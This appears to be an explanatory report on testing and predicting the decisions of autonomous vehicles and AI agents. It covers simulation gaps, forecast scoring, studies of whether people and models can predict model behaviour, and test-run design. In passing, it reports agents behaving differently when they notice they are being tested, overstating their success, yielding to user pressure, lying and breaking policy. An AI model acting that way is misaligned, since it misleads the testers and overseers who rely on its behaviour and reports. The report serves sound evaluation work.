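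Some teams try to reproduce a whole test range in the simulator by scanning it with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. This takes a great deal of work, the simulation may run slower than real time, and it covers only the conditions on that range. Learning from live runs avoids the simulator's errors, but it is expensive and requires a way to keep an unpredictable vehicle safe. In practice, testers use an imperfect simulator to get permission for limited live tests, then use the results to correct the simulator.

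The problem largely disappears for systems that work only in software, such as a program that plays video games, because testers can run them in their real environment. Testers can nearly do the same with language-model agents that use ordinary software, although these agents may behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested.

This problem is still unsolved for driverless vehicles. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Testers become overconfident when a simulator is too easy, and faults in the simulator lead engineers to investigate failures that never happen on the road. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one kind of match between simulation and reality, such as both sensor data and vehicle behaviour. Making the simulated images more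 realistic does not establish that the vehicle will make the same decisions on the road.

*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that combines a real car with virtual traffic. Its developers checked the platform by repeating five kinds of scenario on real roads, including lane changes and roundabouts, and comparing the car's behaviour directly. The car's paths on the platform matched its paths on the road well. This is good evidence that the platform can predict how the same car will behave in similar scenarios, but another car's software may respond to something the platform leaves out.

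A simulator can be right about one part of a system's behaviour and wrong about another. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an aircraft controller that learned in simulation to fly into a target. In real flight it intercepted a virtual target, swinging the rudder heavily back and forth as it had in the simulator. But in three of six flights against a stationary virtual target, the aircraft passed through the target and turned aggressively to find it again. The simulation could not show this because it ended when the aircraft reached the target. Approaches from behind also had an advantage in the simulator that did not clearly appear in flight, though with so few flights this difference could be chance.

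Some researchers now train neural networks to act as simulators. Given a robot's current camera image and next movement, the network generates the image that should follow. These networks are called world models, but they are the tester's tools, not the robot's own record of its surroundings. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced the real-world ranking of eight robot controllers very closely, using 100 hours of processing on a high-end AI chip. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that such agreement depends on which controllers the researchers tried. A simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated images.

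Running a simulator faster can also make it less accurate. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some of these simulators reversed the real ranking of two controllers when researchers set them to generate images in fewer steps. Simulators can err in either direction. Robots scored slightly too high on most tasks in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), while *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found that simulators tended to underestimate robots until researchers trained one simulator further on data from the real robot. Even with a perfect ranking, testers would know only which controller succeeds more often, and they would still have to predict what it does at a particular bush.

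### Writing the prediction down

Before the live run, the team turns its model and simulation results into a prediction that the run could contradict. The Department of Defense asks for testable hypotheses about behaviour, which testers derive from the requirements and from the situations the system will face. For the truck, a prediction might look like this:

| Entry | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Dense bush, 1 metre high, across the left half of a dry gravel track; overcast; full load; 15 km/h; no person seen in the last five minutes; current software version |
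| Perception | First detects the bush at 10 to 14 metres and labels it "vegetation" |
| Reasoning | Registers that the bush blocks its view |
| Action | Stops 3 to 6 metres short |
| Probability | 95% that it stops; 90% that it stops with the expected label and reasoning |
| Surprise in one run | Any other action, or a stop with a different label or for a different reason |
| Surprise in ten runs | Three or more without a stop |

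The conditions include the truck's internal state as well as the scene. The ranges stop the team from deciding afterwards that its prediction covered a halt 20 centimetres from the bush. The team may also lower the simulator's 95% estimate if the simulator has been unreliable in similar conditions.

One run in which the system fails to stop deserves investigation, but it does not refute a model that predicts a 95% chance of stopping. Three failures in ten runs would be much harder to explain. If the model were correct and the runs were independent, three or more failures would happen only about 1.2% of the time.

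Flight testers already write the planned manoeuvres on test cards, so they can easily add the decision they expect from the system. In a February 2026 flight reported in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (2026), one uncrewed aircraft completed the same test points under two companies' autonomy programs, one after the other. Because the aircraft stays the same, testers can more confidently attribute a difference in behaviour to the software.

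### Checking and accepting the model

Testers verify the model by comparing its predictions with what the real software does, usually in simulation first. They then validate it by repeating the comparison in increasingly realistic conditions, ending with live runs. They should try to prove the model wrong by looking for situations where a rival model predicts something different.

Suppose one tester thinks the truck stops when its cameras cannot see past an object, and another thinks it stops for anything taller than 80 centimetres. Both predict a 95% chance of a stop at the dense bush, so a stop there would not help show which tester is right. At a patch of tall reeds that the cameras can see through, the first tester predicts a 5% chance of a stop and the second still predicts 95%. A stop at the reeds would multiply the odds in favour of the second tester's explanation over the first's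 by 19.

When a prediction fails and the testers have ruled out an equipment fault, they revise the model and test it again. Porter and colleagues expect this to take several rounds. They also propose using live results to estimate how likely the simulator is to come acceptably close to reality in each set of conditions. If the team found that this probability was 97% in dry daylight and 60% in rain, for example, they would know that the simulator needs more work for rain.

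A model is accredited for a particular purpose, so it can be good enough for one user and not for another. Testers who want to predict decisions in untested conditions may need to know how the truck's label changes with distance and light. A soldier deciding whether to send the truck out tonight needs a simpler, broadly safe rule, such as keeping it off narrow tracks after rain.

### Is unpredictable behaviour worse than bad behaviour?

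Porter and colleagues argue that, in the long run, unpredictable behaviour may cause more trouble in operations than bad but explainable behaviour. Commanders can plan around a known weakness. The value of doing so depends on the resources the plan requires and the damage a failure would cause.

Suppose one truck always gets stuck in fords deeper than half a metre, which lie on 30% of its routes, and another gets stuck on 2% of its trips for no known reason. Sending the first truck round the fords adds an hour each time, or 0.3 hours per trip on average. The second truck is the worse choice only if getting stuck does more harm than a 15-hour delay, since 2% of 15 hours is also 0.3 hours. The unpredictable truck is therefore better if a crew can pull it out in an afternoon, but the predictable one is probably better if a failure could kill someone. If there is no way round the ford, however,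 the commander can use knowledge of the weakness only to decide not to send the truck.

This calculation assumes that the 2% rate will hold. If the tests took place in summer and nobody knows why the truck got stuck, the rate might be 20% in winter. At that rate, the unpredictable truck would be the worse choice if getting stuck delayed it by more than an hour and a half. The argument for predictability is strongest in this situation, because the testers don't know which rate to use.

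It is weaker when failures are random but occur at a stable rate. A commander who knows that one truck in 50 will get stuck can send a spare without knowing which truck it will be. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) similarly distinguishes aleatory predictability, which concerns chance, from epistemic predictability, which concerns what people know. More knowledge of the truck's decisions would reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

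*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. It compares six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads become more winding, so a simple formula predicts when to use it, while another follows no obvious pattern. The example supports choosing the more predictable of two equally good systems, but it does not show how much performance is worth giving up for predictability. The paper also accepts that people often want AI to produce things they could not have foreseen, in which case it is more useful to predict whether the result will be good than exactly what it will be.

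Knowing a system's weaknesses also helps only if someone changes the plan because of them, and users may not. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks would reduce people's use of an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks, because errors on easy tasks make the tool's performance harder to anticipate. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, but the difficulty of the tasks on which the errors occurred made no significant difference. Soldiers with training and written procedures may respond differently from the participants in this experiment.

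People who work alongside a system also have reasons to want orderly behaviour. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) tested two agents with an assessment designed for human trainees. Hawk, which follows rules drawn partly from experts, scored higher for controlling aircraft than Falcon, which tends to seek highly optimised paths over ordered, repeatable ones. Each agent had only three 30-minute runs, and an assessment designed for people rewards the techniques that people learn. The result is therefore better evidence that assessors value recognisable behaviour than that Falcon's paths were worse.

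An enemy can also exploit predictable behaviour. The Department of Defense suggests that systems that learn in service could have a significant advantage in combat over fixed ones that respond predictably to enemy actions. If a truck stops for every bush, an enemy can halt a convoy with a few cut branches. The testers' model and records help their own side predict the truck's behaviour sooner, but anyone who watches it for long enough can work out the same rule.

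## How accurate are predictions of what an AI system will do?

A forecast that the truck has a 95% chance of stopping is useful only if the truck stops on about 95% of the runs given that forecast. Researchers have measured the accuracy of such forecasts mostly for game-playing programs, classifiers and language models, which can make thousands of decisions at little expense. In most of these experiments, a person or another model predicts the system's choice before seeing it.

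### Success, action and reason

A tester might predict whether the truck will deliver its load on time, what it will do at the bush, or why it will do that. Being good at one of these predictions is little evidence of being good at the others. If the truck delivers on time on 98% of its trips, a tester who always predicts on-time delivery will be right 98% of the time, even without knowing whether the truck stops for bushes.

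Language-model agents with similar success rates can follow different sequences of actions, as Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Behavior Maps*. They compared 100 language models by how likely each was to take the actions in a shared set of recorded runs. In a text-based simulation of household tasks, they found similarities in behaviour that neither success rates nor model size explained.

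Reasons are the hardest to score because nobody can observe them directly. Researchers usually test a predicted reason by using it to predict what the system will do when the input changes. If the truck stops because the bush blocks its view, it should drive on when somebody thins out the branches.

### Scoring a prediction

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of predictions that come true. It means little without a baseline, which is the score a forecaster could get without knowing how the system decides. Suppose the truck passes five bushes and stops at four of them. The table compares forecasts from the team's decision model with two baseline forecasts that each give the same chance of a stop at every bush.

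| Run | What the truck did | Decision model | Always 80% | Always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stopped | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | Stopped | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | Drove on | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | Stopped | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | Stopped | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| **Hit rate** | | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Brier score** | | 0.102 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

All three have the same hit rate, because each considered a stop more likely than not on every run. The Brier score also takes the probabilities into account. To calculate it, testers count a stop as 1 and anything else as 0, subtract the forecast, square the difference, and average the results over all the runs:

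Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

For the decision model, this gives (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.102. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence increases the expected penalty. A tester who believes the chance of a stop is 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Always predicting 80% is perfectly calibrated in this example, but it doesn't help identify which bush the truck will drive past. Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well a forecaster tells such cases apart. AUROC is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a random case where the event happened than to a random case where it didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect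 ranking scores 1. The decision model scores 1 here because it gave its lowest probability to the run without a stop, but five runs are far too few to show that it is reliable.

### People predicting a game-playing program

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) asked 124 people with no background in AI to predict the decisions of a program that had learned a simple strategy game by trial and error. At each of 14 decisions, the program had to attack one of four quarters of a map, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right. Participants made a prediction and then saw what the program did. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw salience maps of what the program had responded to, bars showing the points it predicted for each option, or both.

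Accuracy depended heavily on the situation. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the participants without explanations predicted correctly. At two others, no group did better than guessing. At another, 77% of participants were wrong, mostly because they expected the program to attack an enemy tank that looked weak or threatened an ally. Participants did not improve as they made more predictions. At three decisions, the group with both kinds of explanation did worst and the group with none did best.

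People who had seen both kinds of explanation were significantly better than those who had seen neither at describing how the program made its decisions, but they were not reliably better at predicting its actions. The game was very simple and the participants had only 14 decisions to learn from, so people might do better with more practice.

Some of the same researchers later asked whether the scoring in the 2019 experiment had hidden a benefit. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) gave partial credit for near misses, based on how highly the program had rated the option a person predicted. They still found no significant difference between the groups.

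They also asked 86 people to predict four moves by a program playing a four-in-a-row game on a board of 36 squares. Only ten people predicted the first move correctly, three the second and three the third. Random guessing would give two or three correct answers for each move. About nine in ten people predicted the fourth move, which won the game. Partial credit raised scores on the second move, because most people had picked a square that the program ranked among its top four. With partial credit, people who saw one particular pair of explanations did significantly worse on the first move, which was the only significant difference between groups.

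Partial credit can separate a tester who nearly understands the system from one who doesn't. But two options that the system rates almost equally, such as passing a pedestrian on the left and stopping, may have very different consequences.

### People predicting a classifier

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations helped people predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs before and after seeing explanations, giving 2,166 responses. Hase and Bansal chose examples on which each network was wrong as often as it was right, so participants could not do well just by giving the correct answer.

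Without explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. The researchers tried five kinds of explanation. LIME, which lists the features that contributed most to an output and gives a weight for each, raised accuracy on incomes by about 11 percentage points. Showing a similar example from the training data raised accuracy by about 10 points when students had to predict how the network would respond to an edited input. These were the only two statistically significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The uncertainty was large, so some of the other methods may also have helped.

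Students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. The researchers found no evidence that highly rated explanations led to better predictions. A team therefore cannot choose an explanation tool just by asking testers which one they find clearest. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites a similar finding that highlighting the relevant parts of an image did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about it.

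*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether a language model's explanations of its answers help people predict its other answers. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without GPT-4's explanation to 63.4% with it, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. If explanations make testers much more confident but hardly more accurate, testers may skip test runs they need.

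The explanations improved other language models' predictions much more than people's. Of the two models used as predictors, the stronger improved by about 15 percentage points and the weaker by about 30. On the questions people also answered, a model predictor's answers matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so it is a poor substitute for human testers in such an experiment.

### Predicting success from the demands of a task

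Testers who want to know only whether a language model will answer correctly can get useful forecasts from a description of the task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used a language model to rate questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and how unusual the question is. A rating of 0 means the question does not require the ability, and 5 or more means it requires a great deal. A further rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.

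The researchers then estimated each model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's ability is 2 in logical reasoning and a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, even if the question is easy in every other respect. For more precise forecasts, they trained a simple statistical program on the ratings and the model's past results. The team, which includes José Hernández-Orallo, uses the term "assessor" for a program that predicts another system's score.

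The researchers tested the method on 15 language models and about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of training, and 0.75 for whole benchmarks (collections of test questions) left out of training. Predicting from a model's average score would give an AUROC of 0.5, because every question would get the same chance of success. The forecasts were also well calibrated. Predicted and actual success rates differed by an average of about 1 percentage point for familiar tasks and 4 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same forecasts from the questions' text did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones.

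Most of the questions tested knowledge or reasoning, and few resembled the work of an agent that takes many actions. Few questions were hard enough for the best models, which have improved greatly since. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not show which wrong answer a model will give.

### Asking a model whether it will succeed

An easier way to predict whether a model will succeed at a task is to ask it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. They switched off extended reasoning for this experiment because a model could otherwise solve the task while working out its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't.

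In a second experiment, each model could accept or decline nine tasks in turn, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half. After failing some tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of them, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at identifying the tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

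The researchers also asked for a new estimate after every step of longer software tasks. They expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found an even larger error in estimates that agents made after finishing. Gemini's average estimate of its chance of having succeeded was 77%, but its actual success rate was 22%. These estimates were judgements of completed work rather than forecasts, but testers who accept an agent's report of success could make the same mistake.

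Training can correct much of the overconfidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent learned to state its chance of eventual success at each step, using a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed tasks just as well as before. It could recognise tasks it would fail from the first step, but had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such forecasts could therefore help a team decide which tasks to give the agent, but they are less useful for predicting whether a particular run will succeed.

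### Asking a model what it will do

Models are worse at predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, of behaviours such as lying under pressure and breaking a company's policy. In one set, the researchers recorded, for each of many academic subjects, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They then calculated the correlation between these rates and the model's own predictions, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together and 0 that they were unrelated.

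| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
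| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seem to have some information about how AI systems behave, but little about how they themselves differ from others. They were also biased in their own favour, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models predicted the behaviour of AI systems better, but were no better at identifying how their own behaviour differed.

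Other models' behaviour is a good guide to what a model will do only when the models behave alike. In one set of tests of how agents follow policies, models differed sharply, and predictions based on other models' behaviour had a slightly negative correlation with the actual results. None of the 15 prediction methods had a correlation above 0.24, partly because the predictors saw only the start of a long interaction. Testers should therefore be careful about using one company's agent to predict what another's will do.

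The model's behaviour in similar situations was also an unreliable predictor. When the researchers invented new scenarios from a description of each test, the model's behaviour in them had an average correlation of only 0.14 with its behaviour in the real test. Two scenarios that fit the same description may differ in a detail that affects the model's behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a different method, which infers a model's beliefs from some of its responses and uses them to predict others. The method needed less information about each setting to predict the more capable models, because they were more consistent.

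An earlier experiment, by Binder and colleagues in 2024, suggested that models have special knowledge of themselves. Models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models trained to predict those same answers, according to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that models are simply better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* adds that, in the experiments it examined, a simple statistical program that saw only the input predicted the answers just as well.

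### Does a model's explanation help an outsider?

A model that cannot predict its behaviour in general may still give useful information about a decision it has just made. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, a model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had heart disease. A second model saw this answer and predicted the first model's judgement of a patient who differed in one or two details. It made this prediction both with and without the first model's explanation.

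Explanations from every model made predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. They removed 11% to 37% of the errors that predictors made without them. For example, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors. A model's own explanation helped slightly more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer.

About 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five models that the researchers used as predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An average gain in accuracy therefore gives little assurance about any one decision. The cases were also simple choices between two answers, in which the models had no obvious reason to hide anything.

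Predictors can do fairly well without an explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave one model a transcript of another's behaviour and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would make a large difference. In one example, the model Gemma misread a function that generates random numbers, apparently because its inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

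Three predictor models had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.82 on such questions about Gemma, and one was right about 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The questions test whether a model can identify what drives Gemma's decisions, which is close to predicting the reasons for them. Tools that read Gemma's internal activity did not improve the predictions. The researchers had removed unclear cases and small effects, so ordinary cases would probably be harder to predict.

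Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to answer these questions about themselves, and found that a different model with the same training did just as well. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage for a model's own explanations, but their task was different. They asked models to explain an answer freely rather than say yes or no about a specific change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence on such self-knowledge as mixed. Testers can use an explanation that improves their predictions whether or not it reflects self-knowledge.

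Testers could also ask a model to name a change that would alter its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models did this badly. They tended to propose changes so large that a different answer was almost inevitable, which shows little about where the decision boundary lies. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at proposing changes that altered their answers. Asking the models to give a rationale first made the proposed changes smaller and more like those a person would choose, but less likely to alter the answer.

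### What carries over to vehicles and robots

None of these experiments tested a vehicle, robot or aircraft, so their accuracy figures are not estimates of how well testers can predict what a driverless truck will do. Koujalgi and colleagues mention a self-driving car approaching traffic cones, but only as an illustration.

The scoring methods do carry over, and the team can use them to score the action and the reason separately. For the dense bush, the team predicted in writing a 95% chance that the truck would stop and a 90% chance that it would stop with the expected label and reasoning. If the truck stops because it has labelled the bush a boulder, the squared error is 0.0025 for the action and 0.81 for the reason.

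Predictions of physical actions need more careful definitions than predictions of yes-or-no answers. A truck can stop at any distance from the bush, and "3 to 6 metres short" is easier to get right than "4 to 5 metres short", so two teams can compare their hit rates only if they use the same ranges. They also need to report when they made each prediction. The people in Anderson's experiment saw the current state of the game before predicting each move, but a tester who predicts a whole run in advance also has to foresee the situations that the truck's earlier actions will create.

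Zhou and colleagues' practice of leaving out whole tasks and benchmarks is also worth copying. A team could build its decision model from runs on several tracks and score it on another track. If the Brier score is much worse on that track, the model has probably learned something about the first tracks that does not apply elsewhere.

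## Which test runs are worth doing, and how many are enough?

Live runs use money and range time, so a team should choose runs whose results could change its mind. Porter and colleagues warn that testers may learn less from repeating runs in the middle of a system's operating range than from testing near its edges. They also see little use in a run for which two competing decision models predict the same result.

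### Where rival models disagree

Testers could find out why the truck stops by trying it at a patch of reeds, where the two explanations lead to different predictions. They can choose test sites the same way for the car that may detect rising ground instead of the edge of the road. The last two columns of the table show what testers should believe after one run if they start with even odds.

| Place | Chance of a stop if the car detects the edge | Chance of a stop if it detects the rise | Odds after a stop | Odds after no stop |
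|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb | 0.95 | 0.95 | Even | Even |
| Sheer drop | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 to 1 for the edge | 19 to 1 for the rise |
| Speed hump | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 to 1 for the rise | 19 to 1 for the edge |

The testers update their odds by multiplying them by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result under one model / chance of the result under the other)

At the kerb, the ratio is 1 whatever the car does, so no number of runs there can help distinguish the two models. At the drop, the car has a 0.95 chance of failing to stop under one model and a 0.05 chance under the other, so a single failure to stop moves even odds to 19 to 1 in favour of the first. The hump separates the models just as well, without anyone having to drive a car towards a drop.

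The team needs many more runs when the models disagree only slightly. If one model gave a 70% chance of a stop and the other 50%, the team would need around 35 runs on average to reach odds of 19 to 1.

The odds compare only the models somebody has proposed. A car that stops for any change in the road surface would probably stop at the drop too, and the result would wrongly favour the edge model. The testers might notice this from the recorded reasons or from a run over a patch of fresh tarmac.

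Planning software can make the same comparison for many models and many possible runs. Defence testers already use statistical methods to choose test points, usually to keep statistical error small and make real effects detectable. Porter and colleagues suggest other aims that suit decision models better. One uses Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty between two models is 1 bit at even odds and about 0.29 bits at odds of 19 to 1, so a run at the drop removes about 0.71 bits and a run at the kerb removes none. Another uses the Akaike information criterion, which scores each model by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for every extra adjustable number.

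### Searching for runs that nobody thought of

Testers can design a run to distinguish between two models only after someone has thought of both. To find behavior that no model predicts, they need a way to search the state space.

Combinatorial coverage is the simplest way to choose runs. Many faults occur when just two or three conditions coincide, such as low sun and a wet road, so the team chooses runs that together include every pair of conditions at least once. With 15 factors at four levels each, there are 1,680 pairs, and each run covers 105 of them. A few dozen well-chosen runs can cover every pair, even though the factors have about a billion possible combinations in total. Covering every combination of three conditions takes at least 64 runs, and in practice more.

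This method finds faults that depend on a few listed conditions. It can easily miss a fault that requires a particular combination of four levels, because a set of 30 runs has about a one-in-nine chance of including that combination. It also misses faults that depend on an unlisted factor or on a value between two levels. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that established designs can guarantee adequate coverage when small changes in input can produce large changes in behaviour.

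Testers can find the point where a system's decision changes with far fewer runs if they choose each run after seeing the last result. Suppose the truck pushes through narrow bushes and stops for wide ones, and it switches at some unknown width between 0 and 3.2 metres. Testing every width in steps of 10 centimetres would take 31 runs. Starting at 1.6 metres and halving the remaining range each time would take five. This works only if there is a single switching point and the truck always responds to a given width in the same way. One chance result would send the rest of the search into the wrong half of the range.

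Industry has used such sequential designs for decades, while the US military often plans large test events years in advance. Porter and colleagues say that adapting the methods to autonomous systems is still difficult, for example when screening factors that are categories rather than amounts, such as the type of obstacle.

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, extends boundary search to many factors at once. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes how it works. An engineer chooses which conditions to vary, such as the positions of obstacles or the strength of the current, and how to score each run. The tool runs the vehicle's software in a simulator and builds an approximate model of how the scores depend on the conditions.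 It then picks new runs where the model predicts that scores will vary sharply and where there are few earlier results. After the simulations, it groups similar outcomes and gives the engineer pairs of neighbouring scenarios that ended differently.

In one such pair, an underwater vehicle has to reach a waypoint with limited fuel. Moving one obstacle from 0.80 to 0.79 on the map's scale changes the outcome from a collision to a safe retreat, in which the vehicle calculates that the way around is too long for its fuel and heads for its recovery point. Testers can learn a lot from such a pair because the two runs differ so little. They can also save live runs for cases like these instead of repeating cases whose outcome they already know.

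Noise makes boundaries harder to find. Mullins and colleagues simulated 40,000 scenarios ten times each, with random changes in the current and errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely on the first run, stayed safe but failed its mission on the second, and completed its mission but broke a safety rule on the third. As the researchers added noise to a simplified version of the problem, the boundaries blurred until the search was no better than spacing the runs evenly.

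Scoring distances instead of passes and failures gave better results. In one pair of runs that RAPT found from pass-or-fail scores, the vehicle behaved the same way both times but happened to touch a forbidden area in one of them. A pair found from distances showed a difference in when the vehicle decided to go home, which is far more useful to testers who want to understand its decisions.

RAPT's findings depend on the scores and conditions the engineer chooses. Adding more scores can reveal more kinds of boundary, but the search then covers each one less thoroughly. If the simulator contains kerbs but no drops, the search will never find where the rise-following car fails. The tool also records only outward behaviour, so its results don't always show whether two outcomes came from different decisions. Porter and colleagues recommend it for an early check of rule-based systems and say that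 neural networks need different techniques.

Other programs search directly for failures. *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a program that plans the movements of other road users so that they collide with the car under test. Some of these collisions may provide no information about the car's decisions, because no driver could avoid a vehicle that loses control and swerves into them. The team therefore has to check whether the car could have made a better decision.

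A search for failures also does not measure how common they are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about language models, and it applies equally to vehicles. If a search program finds 50 crashes in 1,000 attempts, the car does not necessarily crash on 5% of its journeys, because the program was designed to make it crash.

### How many matching runs are enough?

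Once a decision model has survived these runs, the team can estimate how often its predictions are correct. If the true rate is r and the runs are independent, the chance of n correct predictions in a row is rⁿ. At a rate of 95%, the chance of 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A team that sees 59 correct predictions in 59 runs can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at least 95%. The 95% confidence means that a model with a true rate below 95% would have less than a 5% chance of passing this test.

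| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no miss | Runs needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions are right at least 95% of the time | 59 | 93 |
| Predictions are right at least 99% of the time | 299 | 473 |

The number of runs needed, all without a miss, is roughly three divided by the error rate the team will accept. A claim of 99.9% accuracy requires 2,995 runs. Ten runs without a miss support a claim of only about 74%.

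The team has to decide in advance what counts as a match, such as a stop with the predicted label and reasoning. Runs that the team used to build or correct the model do not count, and if the team changes the model after a miss, it has to start counting again.

Requiring an unbroken series makes sense only for predictions that are close to certain. The team gave the truck a 95% chance of stopping at the dense bush, so it should expect the truck not to stop in about three of 59 runs. That result would fit the forecast closely, but it would support only the claim that the truck stops there at least 87% of the time. For forecasts like this, the team learns more by comparing the stated probabilities with the results, as the Brier score does.

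These figures also hold only if the runs are independent. Fifty-nine runs past the same bush on one dry afternoon share the same light and leaves, so a mistake in one would probably recur in the others. In a simulator, deterministic software given identical inputs will make the same decision all 59 times, so the 59 runs provide no more evidence than one. Runs of a language-model agent are also not independent if the agent carries memories from one run to the next.

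The other assumption is that the testers draw their runs from the mix of situations the system will meet in service. The car that follows rising ground could match the edge model's predictions on 299 kerb runs, which would support a 99% claim about kerbs but not about drops. Even a random sample can miss rare situations. If one road edge in 1,000 is a drop, a random sample of 299 edges has a 74% chance of containing none. A 99% claim could also be true of a car that drives off every drop it meets, because drops are so rare. The number of runs lets the team put an upper limit on how often predictions fail, but the team has to consider separately how much harm a failure would do.

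### What if nobody knows the real mix?

As Sparrow and colleagues object, testers probably do not know how often each situation will occur, so 299 matches between predicted and actual decisions do not support a general claim of 99% agreement. An enemy makes this worse by looking for situations where the system does badly and creating them.

Sparrow and colleagues propose searching the state space efficiently for problem areas instead of sampling it. Testers can run a boundary search without knowing how often a situation occurs, just as an enemy can look for weak points without knowing this. But Sparrow and colleagues accept that searching may not be enough. If a search finds nothing, the system may be sound, or the testers may have searched the wrong factors.

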